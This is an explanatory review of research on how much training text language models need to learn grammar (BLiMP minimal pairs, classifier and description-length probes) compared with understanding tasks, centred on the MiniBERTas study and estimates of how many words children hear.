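# How much text a language model needs to learn syntax, and how much more it needs to understand language

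## What is being asked, and how syntactic ability is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Most current ones are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017, and they learn a language by training on a large body of text, called a corpus. The amount of text a model needs depends on what it is learning to do. After training on tens of millions of words, a model can tell a grammatical English sentence from a faulty one in most of the cases linguists have devised. Scores on tasks that require understanding, such as answering questions about a passage, keep rising as the corpus grows into the billions of words. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) found in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* that models need 10 to 100 million words to learn most of the grammatical and semantic features tested, and billions for typical understanding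 tasks.

Linguists are interested in the lower figure because it is roughly how much language a child hears. Many of them hold that children hear too little evidence for some grammatical rules to learn them without innate constraints, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. If a model with no built-in grammar learned those rules from a similar amount of text, that would be evidence against this argument. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained on trillions of words is much weaker evidence, because its corpus may contain plenty of evidence for the rules that no child encounters, quite possibly including linguistics textbooks that discuss the test sentences.

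### Words, tokens and training

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Babies Learning Language (2023), a blog by the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank, counts a token as about three quarters of a word, so 10 million English words make roughly 13 million tokens. Text sizes here are in words unless the source gives them in tokens.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, on raw text. The model estimates the probability of a token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to raise the probability of the token that actually occurs there. Nobody marks sentences as grammatical or explains a rule. The model learns grammar because it helps prediction. After *the keys to the cabinet*, for example, a model that keeps track of the subject will put more probability on *are* than on *is*, even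 though the nearest noun is singular.

Two kinds of model recur in this literature. A causal model, such as OpenAI's GPT series, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked model, such as Google's BERT or Meta's RoBERTa, fills in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note that researchers often prefer masked models for understanding tasks, but they question whether these models are good stand-ins for children, since children learn to produce sentences and masked models do not generate text in that way.

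After pretraining, researchers may fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on labelled examples of one task. They usually do this before testing it on GLUE and SuperGLUE, the two collections of understanding tasks that come up most often, so scores on these reflect the labelled examples as well as the pretraining text.

An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. A model that makes ten passes over 10 million words processes 100 million words, but by convention its corpus size is still 10 million. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023 to train the best model on at most 10 or 100 million words, follows this convention. Its organisers, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), defend it in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, partly by arguing that people also replay their experiences. Bazin and colleagues find this defence weak because a child hears an utterance once.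 Since its third edition, the competition has limited training to ten epochs.

### How much language a child hears

Every estimate of how many words a child hears extrapolates from samples of recorded speech. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore et al., 2023) gives a range of 10 to 33 million words by age three, based on Betty Hart and Todd Risley's much-cited work on American families from the 1990s. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) estimates 19 million words in the first four years, based on an average of about 13,000 words a day from a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues.

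*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a range for how many words children hear. Its soft upper bound is a million words a month, and its lower bound, for children in homes with little talk, is 100,000. By age five, that adds up to between 6 million and 60 million words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) keeps the same monthly range and gives 30 to 40 million words as an approximate upper bound by age three.

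Part of the tenfold spread comes from differences in measurement. In *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Emmanuel Dupoux tried to combine four studies, but some had counted words and others utterances or hours. To compare them, he had to assume nine waking hours a day, 400 milliseconds per word and an average utterance length that differed by social class, and he advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt". Studies also differ on whether to count speech that a child overhears, as Gilkerson's figure does. The amount of speech addressed to children can vary by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups, according to Warstadt and colleagues.

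The BabyLM organisers multiplied Gilkerson's range of 2 to 7 million words a year by twelve years to get 24 to 84 million, then rounded up to 100 million. The larger BabyLM corpus is therefore a generous estimate for a twelve-year-old, and well above any of these estimates for a five-year-old. The smaller corpus, at 10 million words, matches the first two to five years. The child's age matters for the poverty of the stimulus argument because the children in the relevant experiments are mostly between three and five. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) estimates that children of those ages have heard roughly 10 to 50 million words. It criticises most modelling work for using either 10 million words or fewer, or 100 million, and skipping the range in between.

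| Learner or corpus | Amount of language | Figure given by |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age five, from Hart and Risley | 15–55 million words | Yang and colleagues |
| Child by age five, from Gilkerson | 10–35 million words | Yang and colleagues |
| Child by age five, outer bounds | 6–60 million words | Frank |
| Child by age twelve | 24–84 million words | Warstadt and colleagues |
| The two BabyLM corpora | 10 and 100 million words | Warstadt and colleagues |
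| BERT | over 3 billion words | Warstadt and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion tokens | Frank |
| Llama 3 | up to 15 trillion tokens | Wilcox and colleagues |

Compared with the larger BabyLM corpus, RoBERTa's corpus is 300 times as large, and Llama 3's, converted to words, is more than 100,000 times as large. Frank roughly estimates that a literate twenty-year-old who reads two or three books a week has encountered at most 400 million words. Understanding scores are still rising at billions of words, which is more than people ordinarily encounter.

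### Knowing the rules and using the language

Grammar tests and understanding tasks measure different abilities, which Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. It includes knowing that *blick* could be an English word and *bnick* could not, or that the verb in *the dogs in my bedroom are asleep* has to agree with *dogs*. Functional competence is the ability to do things in the world with language. It draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of events in a story and working out what other people think.

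Mahowald and colleagues base the division between formal and functional competence on evidence from the human brain. In brain scans, a network of regions, typically in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen to or read sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. Both kinds of competence involve meaning. Formal competence includes knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine, while functional competence includes general knowledge about the things the words stand for. In one of the paper's examples, models handle the form of *the better the syntax, the better the semantics*, yet can have trouble inferring from it that if the syntax is better, so is the semantics.

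The evidence is mixed on whether models are divided internally into formal and functional parts. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five models for the circuits behind five formal and five functional tasks. A circuit is a small part of the network that can perform a given task by itself. The circuits for formal tasks shared little with those for functional tasks, but they also shared little with each other, so the study found no single "grammar module". A different measure did show a division, since a circuit from one formal task performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. It is safest to use the terms "formal" and "functional" only to sort tests, without assuming where in a network the abilities are.

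Functional competence depends on more than the amount of text. Mahowald and colleagues describe formal competence as reaching a high plateau from about the scale of BERT and GPT-2. Scale alone improved functional competence less consistently, and developers turned to training on human feedback and on particular tasks. Hanna and colleagues likewise attribute the marked recent improvement in reasoning to intensive training after pretraining. A learning curve plots a score against the amount of pretraining text, so it does not account for this later training.

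### Minimal pairs

Researchers usually test formal competence with minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A causal model gives a probability for each token based on the tokens before it, and the probability of the sentence is the product of these. Because the product is tiny, researchers add the logarithms instead, which gives the same ranking. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

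| Token | Probability, *annoy* | Natural log | Probability, *annoys* | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| cats | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.0004 | −7.82 | 0.00001 | −11.51 |
| Tim | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| . | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| **Sum** | | **−25.55** | | **−28.55** |

The first sum is higher (less negative) by 3, so the grammatical sentence is about twenty times as probable and the model passes. In this made-up example, *Tim* is twice as likely after the wrong verb form as after the right one. That difference is too small to change the result here, but it could if the sums were closer, so some studies compare only the probabilities of the critical word. A masked model doesn't predict tokens from left to right, so researchers usually score a sentence by hiding each token in turn and adding up the logarithms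 of the probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens.

A low probability alone is weak evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical, since long sentences and sentences with rare words get low probabilities too. Comparing two sentences that match in length and vocabulary removes most of these effects. The method also needs no fine-tuning. In older tests that trained a classifier on sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, the classifier might have learned the grammar from the labels. Random guessing scores 50%. Linguists still disagree over whether preferring the grammatical sentence in a pair amounts to knowing a rule.

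### BLiMP and its human scores

Most of the grammar scores in this field come from one collection of such pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built under the same lead author as the BabyLM findings. BLiMP has 67 sets, called paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. Every paradigm tests one narrow contrast, and the paradigms fall into 12 broader phenomena, of which these are five:

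| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Binding (what a pronoun can refer to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Island effects (phrases that a question word cannot leave) | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Negative polarity items (words like *ever*, which need a negative or similar setting) | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
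| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. |

The last two depend on meaning as much as on structure, so a BLiMP average is a little broader than "syntax" suggests.

Linguists on the team wrote a template for each paradigm, fixing the order of phrases in the good and the bad sentence. A script then filled the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, which the team had annotated with grammatical and semantic features so that, for instance, a verb would get a suitable object. The two sentences in a pair contain the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. Some sentences are odd (*Sam ran around some glaciers*), but the oddity affects both members of the pair equally. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates also produce little structural variety.

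A model cannot do well on BLiMP just by knowing which words tend to appear next to each other. Warstadt and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from the four before it using counts from 3.1 billion tokens, and it got 61.2% of the pairs right. GPT-2, a transformer trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, got 81.5%. A high average can hide failure on a particular construction. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores 84.2% overall but 49.6%, about chance, on one paradigm about reflexive pronouns.

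BLiMP's human scores come from people in the United States who were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowd-work site, and reported being native English speakers. Twenty people judged five pairs from each paradigm, choosing the more acceptable sentence as the models do. They made 6,700 judgments, covering only 335 of the 67,000 pairs. The team dropped two further paradigms because most judges disagreed with the intended answer on more than one of the five pairs.

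These judgments give two measures of human agreement with BLiMP. The majority vote matched BLiMP's answer on 96.4% of pairs. Individual people matched it 88.6% of the time, ranging from 83.9% on control and raising (for example, *There was bound to be a fish escaping* versus *There was unable to be a fish escaping*) to 97.5% on the agreement of reflexive pronouns. The human baseline beside model scores is normally the individual figure. A model that scores in the high eighties therefore does about as well as a typical crowd worker judging the pairs alone, slips of attention included, but is still below the 96.4% that the same twenty people reach by majority vote.

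## The experiment behind the claim: one model design trained on 1 million to 30 billion words

The claim that grammar takes tens of millions of words and understanding takes billions comes from one experiment. Zhang and colleagues at New York University gave the same tests to sixteen models that differed mainly in how much text they were trained on, and drew a learning curve for each kind of test. The first version of their paper, from November 2020, used two kinds of test, the BLiMP minimal pairs and a set of understanding tasks. The final version, from August 2021, added a test of factual knowledge and fitted the curves with a different formula, but the main estimates did not change.

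### The MiniBERTas

Twelve of the sixteen models are called MiniBERTas and follow RoBERTa's design. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained them from scratch, three on each of four corpora of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, as described in *Learning Which Features Matter*. To get text like BERT's, they sampled whole Wikipedia articles and whole books from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books, at a ratio of about three to one. They trained 25 models with different settings (model size, batch size, number of training steps) on each of the three smaller corpora, but had the resources for only ten on the billion-word corpus. For each corpus, they kept the three models of the same size that had the lowest perplexity.

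Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden tokens in text it did not train on. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent, on average, to guessing among four equally likely tokens. The perplexities and model sizes in the table below come from NYU MLL's download page for the models, *RoBERTa Pretrained on Smaller Datasets*. The figure for RoBERTa itself comes from the release post, *The MiniBERTas* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

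| Corpus | Models | Parameters | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 125 million | – | None (random parameters) |
| 1 million words | 3 | 45 million | 134–153 | Wikipedia and books |
| 10 million words | 3 | 125 million | 10.8–11.6 | Wikipedia and books |
| 100 million words | 3 | 125 million | 4.6–5.0 | Wikipedia and books |
| 1 billion words | 3 | 125 million | 3.8–4.3 | Wikipedia and books |
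| About 30 billion words | 1 (RoBERTa-base) | 125 million | 3.4 | Wikipedia, books, news and web pages |

RoBERTa-base is the smaller of the two RoBERTa models in general use. Its training corpus is 160 gigabytes, which Warstadt and colleagues converted to roughly 30 billion words. The three models with random parameters have RoBERTa-base's architecture but no training, so their scores are the baseline for a model that has learned nothing. The sizes of the four small corpora are in tokens on the download page but in words in the papers. If tokens are right, the corpora have about a quarter fewer words than the papers state, which hardly matters when each corpus is ten times the size of the one before.

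The models vary more than "one model design" suggests. The million-word models are much smaller than the rest, because a large model would overfit so little text. RoBERTa-base was trained on text from different sources than the MiniBERTas, as well as on more text, and this affects the results at the top of the range.

### From scores to a learning curve

The tests have different scoring scales, so Zhang and colleagues put them all on one. For each test they first fitted a curve to the models' scores:

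P(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) · e^(−α·n^β)

Here n is the number of words in the corpus and P(n) is the expected score. P₀ is the score with no pretraining, and P∞ is the ceiling that the curve approaches as the corpus grows. The numbers α and β determine where the rise happens and how gradual it is. Psychologists have used the same formula for how people improve with practice, with n as the number of attempts. The fitting program looks for the values of P₀, P∞, α and β that bring the curve closest to the measured scores.

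Zhang and colleagues then apply min-max normalisation, subtracting P₀ from each score and dividing by P∞ − P₀, so that every curve starts at 0 and levels off at 1. When they write that a model has made 90% of the attainable improvement, they mean that its curve has risen 90% of the way from its fitted start to its fitted ceiling.

Suppose two tests both have α = 0.00073 and β = 0.5. On test A, an untrained model scores 50 and the ceiling is 90. On test B, the untrained model already scores 85 and the ceiling is 95. (These numbers are invented.)

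| Corpus | Normalised score | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 million words | 0.52 | 70.7 | 90.2 |
| 10 million words | 0.90 | 86.0 | 94.0 |
| 100 million words | 1.00 | 90.0 | 95.0 |

The normalised curves show when scores improve but not by how much. The curves for tests A and B are identical, and both reach 90% at 10 million words. By then, however, the score on A has risen 36 points, with 4 still to come, while the score on B has risen only 9, with 1 still to come.

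"Attainable" improvement here means improvement up to the highest score this kind of model can reach, however low that is. If every model does badly on a test, a model can make 90% of the attainable improvement and still fail most of the items. If scores are still rising at 30 billion words, the highest reachable score is unknown, and any percentage based on it is an extrapolation.

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues used a logistic (S-shaped) curve on a logarithmic scale and set 0 and 1 at the worst and best scores any model got. This avoids extrapolating, but it treats the best model, usually RoBERTa-base, as the ceiling. Both versions give the same estimates for the probes, so the choice of formula doesn't seem to matter much there.

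The small number of points is a bigger worry. The formula has four free parameters and is fitted to only six corpus sizes, counting zero. Zhang and colleagues estimate that probing scores as a whole reach the 90% mark below 20 million words, but they had no model between 10 million and 100 million, so the estimate comes from the formula's shape. They had only one model at the largest size, and they counted its score three times to give it the same weight as the other sizes.

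A smooth formula also cannot represent a sudden jump. In *Attention Head Specialization* (2026), small BERT models developed attention patterns that match syntactic relations at a critical corpus size, which was the same for the most common relations. (Attention is how a transformer uses other words when it processes a given word.) If models often learn grammar in such jumps, training on corpora that differ tenfold in size can only show which two sizes a jump falls between.

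### Classifier probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal states to test whether they contain a given feature. Zhang and colleagues used ten probing tasks from Tenney, Xia and colleagues' *What do you learn from context?* (2019). In each task, the probe gets one or two marked stretches of a sentence and predicts whether a proposed label fits them.

| Task | Type | Example | Correct label |
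|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Syntactic | [Atmosphere] is always [fun] | Nominal subject |
| Relations | Semantic | The [burst] has been caused by water hammer [pressure] | Cause and effect |
| Winograd coreference | Common sense | [Characters] entertain audiences because [they] want people to be happy | Same referent |

The frozen model reads the whole sentence and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The probe combines the vectors inside each marked stretch into one, and a two-layer network then estimates the probability that each possible label applies. Since the probe receives only the vectors from the marked stretches, any information about the rest of the sentence has to come through the pretrained model. The score is F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true labels it finds.

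Three of the ten tasks are syntactic (parts of speech, dependencies, and constituents such as noun phrases), six are semantic, and one, Winograd coreference, tests common sense. On most tasks, performance rises sharply below a million words of training text, improves fastest at around a million, and is nearly flat by 100 million. The syntactic tasks as a group reach 90% of their attainable improvement at about 10 million words. The semantic group improves a little later and is still improving slowly after 100 million.

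On Winograd coreference, by contrast, performance doesn't rise significantly until the model has trained on somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The grammar of the example sentence doesn't settle who *they* are, so a reader has to know that entertainers want to please people. Zhang and colleagues take this late rise to suggest that common sense needs more text than syntax or word meaning does, but they add that this dataset is smaller than the others and that results on Winograd problems depend heavily on how researchers set up the task.

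The release post gives some of the absolute gaps, which the normalised scores don't show. The model trained on a million tokens is 7.1 F1 points behind RoBERTa-base on dependencies and 24.3 points behind on relations. So the early curve for dependencies partly reflects how little was left to learn, at least in a form this probe can detect. Dependency scores also stop improving sooner, at about 10 million tokens, compared with about 100 million for relation scores.

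Another test of the same twelve models indicates that syntax takes more text to learn. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, used structural probes, which try to rebuild a sentence's whole parse tree from the distances between its word vectors. In raw scores averaged over the three models at each size, the probe recovered 56% of the connections between words at 1 million words of training text, 61% at 10 million, 69% at 100 million and 74% at 1 billion. The largest gain came between 10 million and 100 million words, and scores had not leveled off by 1 billion. Scores on Zhang and colleagues' syntactic tasks may level off so early because naming the relation between two marked words is easier than working out which words are related.

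An older objection to all classifier probes is that a probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only get right by memorising it. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. The warning still appears in reviews of the field, such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

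Zhang and colleagues did not run control tasks. They argue that they are comparing models with each other, and that the models with random parameters already show how much the probe can do on its own, so anything above that level must come from pretraining. That seems right for the question of when scores rise, but a probe can't show whether a pretrained model uses the features the probe finds in it.

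### Description-length probes

The second method is meant to measure how easily a probe can extract a feature, as well as its final accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020) introduced it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* after finding accuracy to be a poor guide. When they probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, a probe using vectors from one layer got 97.5% of the real labels right, but also 91.9% of the random control labels.

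Their alternative treats the labels as a message. Alice has the model's vectors and the correct labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Both can train a probe on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next ones. If the vectors show a clear pattern, the predictions are good and Alice needs few bits to correct them. On the same ELMo layer, the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, so a probe can memorise random labels, but sending them takes over five times as many bits.

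Zhang and colleagues used the version called online coding, which works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples into 11 portions. The first is a thousandth of the data, and each later portion roughly doubles the running total, so that the last one is half of the data.
2. Send the labels of the first portion with no prediction at all. With two possible answers, yes and no, each label costs one bit.
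3. Train a probe on the first portion and use it to encode the labels of the second. Train a new probe on the first two portions and use it for the third, and so on up to the last.
4. Add up the bits.

In symbols, the total length is

L = t₁ · log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(Yᵢ₊₁ | Xᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 1 to 10

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion and K is the number of possible labels, here 2. Xᵢ₊₁ and Yᵢ₊₁ are the vectors and labels of portion i + 1, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on portions 1 to i gives to those labels.

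For example, sending 10,000 yes-or-no labels without any prediction takes 10,000 bits. If a probe trained on the first half gives each correct label in the second half a probability of 0.95, each of those 5,000 labels takes −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.074 bits, and the second half takes about 370 bits. If the vectors are less helpful and the probability is only 0.6, the second half takes about 3,700 bits. A feature that a probe can learn from a few examples therefore gives a short total, because the probe starts predicting well early.

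Before running it, Zhang and colleagues had expected the description-length curve to rise later than the ordinary probing curve, on the idea that a small model might contain a feature in a form that is hard to extract. The two curves turned out nearly the same. Most of the shortening happens below 100 million words, and sooner for syntax. (The Winograd results followed no usable curve, probably because the probes never learned the task.)

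The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The description length has a data part, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob already had the fully trained probe, and a model part, which is the number needed to send the probe itself. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues point out that on most tasks the data part varied far more between corpus sizes than the model part did. The data part is the error of a probe trained on all the examples, so the description length mostly measures the same thing as the first method. The model part, which should be closer to ease of extraction, started to fall on many tasks once the corpus was large enough, but the drop was small and did not appear on every task.

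### Grammatical judgments

The third method, the BLiMP minimal pairs, needs no probe. For this method, Zhang and colleagues plotted the raw percentages and listed every model's score. The table averages the scores of the three models at each size.

| | 1M words | 10M | 100M | 1B | RoBERTa-base (30B) | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 58.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
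| Determiner–noun agreement | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | 61.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 86.9 |
| Island effects | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65.8 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report that a 100-million-word model comes within 9 points of people on BLiMP and gains only 6 more from further text. Those figures describe the best of the three 100-million-word models, which scores 79.7%. On average, the three score about 10 points below people and 7 points below RoBERTa-base. Either way, BLiMP scores rise more slowly than scores on the syntactic probes. The models make about 62% of the gain from chance (50%) to RoBERTa-base's score by 10 million words and 80% by 100 million.

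The models learn agreement first, and Zhang and colleagues place nearly all of that improvement between 1 million and 10 million words. This fits determiner–noun agreement (*this cat* against *this cats*) well, but subject–verb agreement less well, because its score rises another 14 points after 10 million words.

The models learn wh-dependencies next. In these, a question word or relative pronoun is linked to a gap elsewhere in the sentence, as *what* is linked to the gap after *fix* in *What did John fix?* They include filler–gap dependencies and island effects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these take more text to learn because the two ends of the dependency are far apart and because such sentences are rarer than agreement, which appears in almost every sentence. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment does not separate them.

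The paper also says that models make 90% of their possible improvement on wh-dependencies between 1 million and 100 million words, but its published scores show smaller gains. By 100 million words, the models have made about 40% of the improvement from the million-word level to RoBERTa-base on island effects, and just over half on filler–gap dependencies. At 10 million words, they still perform at chance on islands. The scores therefore don't support the claim that 100 million words are nearly enough for these constructions, which matter most in arguments about the poverty of the stimulus.

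Accuracy on quantifiers never improves much with more training text. The test pairs contrast sentences such as *Nobody ate more than two cookies* and *Nobody ate at least two cookies*, and even RoBERTa-base gets only 70% of them right. Zhang and colleagues think the difference between such sentences may depend on pragmatics, meaning what speakers imply by choosing one expression over another, and that this could be hard to learn from text.

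The averages also hide irregular curves for individual paradigms. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, followed all 67 BLiMP paradigms through a single pass over the training text, so that later measurements reflect more new text. In four small models trained on 10 or 100 million tokens, 27% of the curves were what they call ill-behaved, meaning the score fell or swung up and down without settling. In six models trained on 300 billion tokens, the share was still 22%. These curves track progress within one training run, whereas Zhang and colleagues' curves compare finished models. Still, a paradigm whose score swings up and down within one run is unlikely to give a smooth curve across runs.

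Bazin and colleagues reviewed this and later work and agree that much of the learning happens below 10 million words. They also conclude that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any syntactic benchmark.

### Facts and understanding tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested factual knowledge with LAMA, a set of over 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements built from databases and question–answer pairs. In a typical statement, the blank is someone's place of birth, and the model is right if it gives the correct word the highest probability. The model gets no further training, so the score depends only on what it learned in pretraining. On most parts of LAMA, scores rise fastest after 100 million words, and many do not clearly level off by 30 billion. Scores on the part closest to common sense, which draws on a database called ConceptNet, rise by more than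 five percentage points between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

The last method is fine-tuning on five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event (COPA). It also judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether a writer is committed to the truth of a clause (CommitmentBank). Probing leaves the model frozen, but fine-tuning adjusts all of it, which is closer to how people used such models in practice.

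For most of the five tasks, the fitted curve is steepest beyond a billion words. On a logarithmic scale, a curve of this form is always steepest where it has covered 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of its rise. So on most of these tasks, a model trained on a billion words has made less than two thirds of the improvement that the curve projects. Only CommitmentBank shows any sign of levelling off at 30 billion words, and Zhang and colleagues expected the models to keep improving with 10 to 100 times more text.

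Two features of the design favor this result. Zhang and colleagues chose the five tasks because they expected scores on them to vary a lot between these corpus sizes, so the SuperGLUE curve probably looks steeper than it would with all eight. The more serious problem is that the steep part of the curve lies between the billion-word MiniBERTas and RoBERTa-base, where the text changes in kind as well as in amount. RoBERTa-base also trained on news and web pages, which might help with a task like BoolQ regardless of their quantity. In the release post, the group call BERT's sources "decently representative" of RoBERTa's and say they left out the rest because some of it was too difficult to obtain or reproduce. The late rise on Winograd coreference falls entirely within the same step, so the same doubt applies to it.

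This problem affects the LAMA results less, because part of their rise falls inside the range where the sources stay the same. The evidence that models learn facts later than agreement is therefore stronger than the evidence that understanding takes billions of words. Another reason to be careful with the figure of billions is that, in Google's experiments with its T5 model, training on about 500 million tokens could work roughly as well as training on 34 billion for similar tasks.

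### The two explanations that Zhang and colleagues offer

Zhang and colleagues describe the cause of the later gains on understanding tasks as an open question. A model trained on 100 million words has most of the linguistic features they tested for but may still do poorly on SuperGLUE, so they infer that some other kind of knowledge or skill is involved, and they propose two candidates.

One possible explanation is factual and commonsense knowledge. The Winograd and LAMA curves both rise late, as this explanation requires. The preprint also argues that this is expected because people pick up common sense mainly from outside language, so a model that has only text should need far more text than a person hears. But the overall LAMA curve begins to slow between 1 billion and 30 billion words, while the SuperGLUE curve does not. If facts were the full explanation, the two curves should slow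 together. They might also differ because LAMA tests only single-word answers and certain kinds of fact.

The other possible explanation is that small models contain the linguistic features but do not use them during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues base this on Warstadt and colleagues' work with the same models, which found that the models represent many grammatical features early but need billions of words before they rely on them more than on surface patterns such as word order. If the features kept getting easier to extract, the description-length probes should have detected it, but they did not.

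Zhang and colleagues do not take this as a refutation. The probes read the outputs of a frozen model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model, so a feature that is hard to extract from the frozen model may be easy to extract with fine-tuning. Description length also depends on the particular dataset and its size, so it measures the feature only indirectly. They suggest repeating the measurement while fine-tuning the whole model. In the preprint, they propose a more direct check, removing a feature from a model's internal states to see whether the model's performance on a task drops.

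## Other studies that compare corpus sizes

The estimate of 10 to 100 million words comes from masked models of a single design. Other studies have compared corpus sizes using different kinds of model. Some train a separate model on each amount of text, as Zhang and colleagues did, while others test copies of one model saved during a long training run. Nearly all find that models learn simple agreement first, but they agree much less about how much text models need to learn the rest of grammar.

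### Recurrent networks on 2 to 80 million words

Before transformers became standard, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and keep a running summary of it. To test how more text affects their grammar, van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, trained 125 LSTMs on Wikipedia text. They combined five network sizes with five corpus sizes (2, 10, 20, 40 and 80 million words) and drew five samples of text for each corpus size.

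They tested each increase with a Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence that two groups of models differ in accuracy. A value above 10 is strong evidence of a difference, and a value below 1 is evidence of no difference. The Bayes factor was about 5,500 for the step from 2 to 10 million words, and 0.1, 12.9 and 0.2 for the next three doublings. The only clear gain after 10 million words therefore came between 20 and 40 million.

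That pattern fits the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' range, but accuracy levelled off at very different values depending on the construction. When the verb directly followed its subject (*the author has books*), accuracy was 95.6% at 2 million words and above 99% from 10 million. With a distracting noun in between (*the author next to the guards has books*), accuracy kept improving as the corpus grew. Accuracy on agreement inside a relative clause without *that* (*the movies the security guard has are good*) levelled off at around 70%. For reflexive pronouns separated from their antecedent by a relative clause, accuracy stayed between 61% and 76%, whatever the size of the network or the corpus.

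When two verbs were joined by *and*, the LSTMs oddly did worse on *the authors laugh and have books* than on *the authors know many different languages and have books*, although the second verb is closer to its subject in the first sentence. Training on more than 10 million words improved results only on the long sentence. A model that had learned a general rule for coordinated verbs should do at least as well on the short one.

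Van Schijndel and colleagues also estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every further doubling of the corpus would remove the same percentage of errors as the step from 20 to 40 million words. If a doubling removes 10% of errors, halving the error rate takes about 6.6 doublings, or nearly 100 times as much text. If it removes 5%, halving takes 13.5 doublings, or nearly 12,000 times as much. By this method, the models would need over 10 billion tokens to match people on any of the constructions where they still trailed. But the estimate depends heavily on which doubling sets the rate. For long coordinated phrases, it is 10^10 tokens using the doubling to 40 million words and 2 × 10^16 using the doubling to 80 million.

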